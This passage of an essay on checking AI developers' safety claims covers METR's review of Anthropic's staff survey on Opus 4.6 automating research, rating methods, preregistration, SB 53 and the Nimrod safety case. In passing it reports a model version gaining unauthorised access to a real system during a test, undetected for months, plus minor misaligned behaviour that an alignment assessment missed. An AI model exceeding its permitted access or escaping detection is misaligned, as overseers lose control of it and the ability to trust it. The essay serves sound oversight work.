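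| Conclusion | The risk from automated research in any field is very low | AI research stood in for every field, and full automation for every dangerous speed-up |

The answer scale was the survey's most serious flaw. Its lowest box covered everything from 0 to 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even a unanimous survey could not support "very low". METR rated this a significant issue and the small number of respondents a minor one, which is the right order. If 16 randomly chosen employees all ticked the lowest box, up to 17% of staff might still disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce that figure but would not narrow the range the box covers.

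The follow-up could bias the result even if the conversations were fair. A laboratory that repeats only its positive tests ends up with fewer positives, because it never looks for mistakes among the negatives. Anthropic explained that the five had been predicting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, so it rated the issue minor.

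It gave the same rating to the survey's wording, which let respondents tell which answer would be convenient. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and its opening line told respondents that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

The missing answer was a more serious problem. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative answer. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct this, but it recommends that readers use the original review.

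Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, preferably with evidence comparing the fields. Anthropic also assumed that danger required full automation. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the overall direction.

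### What the three ratings separate

METR rates each major claim in three ways. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the report explains the evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities that a little more disclosure would settle. "Analytical rigour" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the author is realistic about how strong it is. "Agreement" is whether METR believes the claim after considering all the evidence, including evidence from outside the report.

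These are the ratings from the updated review:

| Anthropic's claim | Information | Rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not rated | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |
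| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Not rated | Sufficient | Agree |
| If confidence falls, future reports must be more comprehensive | Not rated | Sufficient | Agree |

A single overall grade would have forced METR to either endorse a weak argument or reject a conclusion it believed. Separate ratings avoided both and showed Anthropic what to repair. The second row is the most revealing because METR agreed with the claim about capabilities and with the final verdict, but was unsure that the claim was enough to establish the verdict.

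The severity scale is less helpful. An issue is "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty, and "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR had other reasons to accept the conclusion, so it found no critical issues. It wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were inadequate. The same flaw could therefore get a milder rating because of evidence outside the report. A reader who sees "no critical issues" could easily think the argument was nearly sound. It would be clearer to rate rigour only on the evidence in the report, and to leave outside evidence to the agreement rating.

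Besides the outside evidence, METR had examples of the model's mistakes and details Anthropic had privately shared about how staff used the model. These helped, though METR said it would still have needed the outside evidence to accept "very low".

Based on the survey alone, Anthropic could have written: "Fifteen of the 16 employees we surveyed thought it less likely than not that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Four of them said so only after we questioned their first answers. The sixteenth did not answer directly." This wording omits "very low", which would need evidence from outside the survey.

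### When a survey of experts is good evidence

Developers will probably keep using such surveys, because models are becoming too capable for the available tests. But a developer that relies on a survey also needs evidence that the respondents' beliefs are accurate.

METR has reason to doubt the accuracy of Anthropic staff's judgments about AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The trial shows that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect they have just experienced. Because the developers overrated AI, it does not suggest that Anthropic's staff were underrating it. METR especially doubted that employees who had not used a model for long could judge how capable it might become with better tools.

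It recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1%)", or letting people write any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how much each person had used the model.

Survey designers can also use a form of positive control. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts answer extra questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and those who do well get more weight. Anthropic could ask its staff to predict how the model will do on next month's internal tasks, then compare the predictions with the results. Bad predictions would be a strong reason to distrust the survey, though good ones would not prove that staff have good judgement about catastrophe.

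### What outside reviewers can see

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section, which has eight numbered claims. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for independent evaluators. In November, METR reviewed the section on automated research with much better access.

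| METR's review in 2026 | Material | Anthropic's control over the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The report, non-public details and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk very low; evidence inadequate |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither | Risk low; methodology questioned |
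| November, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low; early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

Reviewers who have only the report can check whether the argument is coherent and whether it overlooks something well known, but they cannot find a transcript that the author left out. Their agreement therefore supports the conclusion less than agreement from people who have examined the evidence.

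In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had not caught, and concluded that there might be more still undetected. METR's independent observation was in effect an accidental positive control, which showed that the assessment had missed at least some faults.

Reviewers with better access may not be able to publish all the evidence they saw. The November review accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see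 how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. That trust matters because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks outsiders should mainly produce and publish new evidence, so that other scientists can form their own view of the risk and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra took part in METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face but writes in a personal capacity.

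No reviewer can verify "low" if nobody has defined it. Labelling does not produce the missing evidence, but it is still useful at this stage because an author who cannot fill in the scope or the numbers learns that the claim is vague.

### Which remedies catch which faults

Kaur recommends that developers preregister their evaluations. Before deciding on a release, they would publish which harms they will test for, what failure rate they want to detect, how they will choose the cases, and what result would change the decision. In Anthropic's survey, a plan written beforehand could have specified whom to follow up with and how to count missing answers.

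Some evidence from medicine suggests that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-treatment trials funded by an American research institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Someone has to compare the finished report with the preregistered plan. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found only nine that had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. Preregistration suits a fixed test better than an open-ended search, where testers need the freedom to follow up surprises. For a search, developers can at least register the budget and the stopping rule.

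Reporting standards deal with missing information. STREAM, published in 2025 by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It lists what developers should report, including how the test relates to the threat, how they graded the answers, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same test. It also includes a three-page template. A standard like this would expose a missing denominator at once. It would probably not have exposed Anthropic's assumption that only full automation is dangerous, because a developer can report every detail of a test and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

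Reviewers whose job is to find defeaters are better at catching faulty reasoning. METR found both missing steps in the February argument this way. The work took about seven weeks, so a developer cannot do this for every claim and should reserve it for claims that would change the release decision if they were false. The reviewers need access to the evidence and the right to publish their objections, including any the developer hasn't answered. This is probably the most effective of these remedies for an important claim.

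Reviewers can also check a report against a list of fallacies, which takes less effort. William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy in 2006 for people who write and review safety arguments but have no training in logic. Its fallacies include omitting key evidence, arguing in a circle and generalising from too few cases. A list can remind a reviewer to look for omitted evidence, but the reviewer needs knowledge of the system to identify what is missing.

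### What the law can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

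Federal law covers deceptive marketing, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had built the tool to classify only academic writing, and it was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. Workado had widened the scope of its claim in the way described above, and the FTC could prove it because the company had stated a number.

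Verdicts such as "low risk" are much harder to prove false than specific claims, so a developer that fears a penalty may become vaguer. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Requiring developers to state the basis for each major claim as well would make vagueness less attractive.

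The law is also better suited to deliberate deception than to sincere mistakes. Mowshowitz lists criticisms of Anthropic from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter to Congress on the models' attacks on real systems. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. An exemption for good faith exists because people make hurried interpretations like this one. A reviewer who asked what else could explain the transcripts might have caught it before the letter went out.

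### The Nimrod and the assumption of safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written most of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review published in 2009, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because people thought they already knew the answer, they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

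The safety case also rated a fuel leak as "improbable", which it defined as happening once or twice in the life of the fleet. This rating relied on judgement, but it could have been checked against maintenance records, which showed about 40 leaks a year.

Thirty years without such a fire was a null result that had some value as evidence. But engineers added the air-to-air refuelling equipment in 1982, so the earlier years were evidence about an aircraft without it. The leaks were also a possible source of evidence about how close the fleet had come to a fire, which could not be learned from the record.

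METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 relied partly on a similar null result, the model's clean record in public use. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. METR's statement about public use remained true, but the delay shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven months. An author who cites a clean record should say who was looking for failures and how likely they were to notice one.

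The same applies to safeguards that everyone believes are working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the classifier gap that led Anthropic to revise its February verdict on biological and chemical weapons had lasted eleven months. A label reading "classifiers on (design document; not tested on this platform)" would have given someone a reason to check.

### Objections to labelling

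Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases used merely to rubber-stamp a decision. Labels could become a formality too. An author can fill in every field of a template with plausible text, and the tidy table may then convince readers more than it should.

Introducing a checklist may not be enough to improve results. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. When Ontario later introduced checklists across the province, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant change in deaths at 101 hospitals, nearly all of which reported using them. The hospitals differed in other ways, and Ontario's death rate was already low, but one likely explanation is that staff in some hospitals ticked the boxes without changing what they did.

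A reviewer can spot-check a report for overclaims by picking ten labels at random and tracing each one back to the test logs. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the ten have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The author should not know in advance which labels the reviewer will pick.

Labels also take time, and a system card may contain hundreds of claims. Most don't need a full label. The author can reserve the template for claims the conclusion depends on and write a single line for the rest. Kaur argues that laboratories already have the data her reporting template needs from running an evaluation. That is true of counts, dates and versions, but measuring a detection rate takes more work. An author who hasn't measured it can write "not measured" in a few seconds, and readers can then decide how much to discount the result.

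A deeper objection is that people arguing that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, but say that a proper safety case is meant to focus on collecting evidence from the start of development.

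After the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would focus on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. The new name might not have changed much, because an author who expects a system to be safe can write a reassuring risk case too.

Labels don't remove this bias either, because the author still chooses which tests to run and which results to cite. Dividing the work helps more. The author can fill in the claim, scope and numbers, while someone with no stake in the release fills in the assumptions and looks for omitted results. If the two disagree about the basis of a claim, the report should include both opinions.

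### A one-page checklist

For each claim that could change the decision, trace the headline back to the test record and answer these questions.

Wording

1. Does "none" in the summary mean "none found"?
2. Does each verb match the evidence, or has "predicts" become "causes"?
3. Is "low", "rare" or "unlikely" defined next to the word?

Scope

4. Are the version, safeguards, users and attackers in the headline the same as in the test?
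5. If the result comes from an older model, what justifies using it for this one?
6. How did someone check that the test ran under the stated conditions?

Numbers

7. Are the failures and the cases both there, in the same unit?
8. What happened to missing, excluded or changed answers?
9. Did anyone recheck the reassuring results as carefully as the worrying ones?
10. How often would this test or search catch a known fault?

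Reasoning

11. What did the developer measure, and what does the headline describe instead?
12. If the claim rests on opinions, could the respondents have expressed the level of risk being claimed?
13. Which step would fail first if the conclusion were false?
14. Would the evidence in the report be enough for someone who did not already believe the conclusion?

Review

15. Did the developer fix the decision rule before it saw the results?
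16. What could outside reviewers see, and what could the developer remove from their report?
17. Which objections remain unanswered, and where can a reader find them?

If an answer is missing, write "not reported" and narrow the claim until it no longer depends on that answer.
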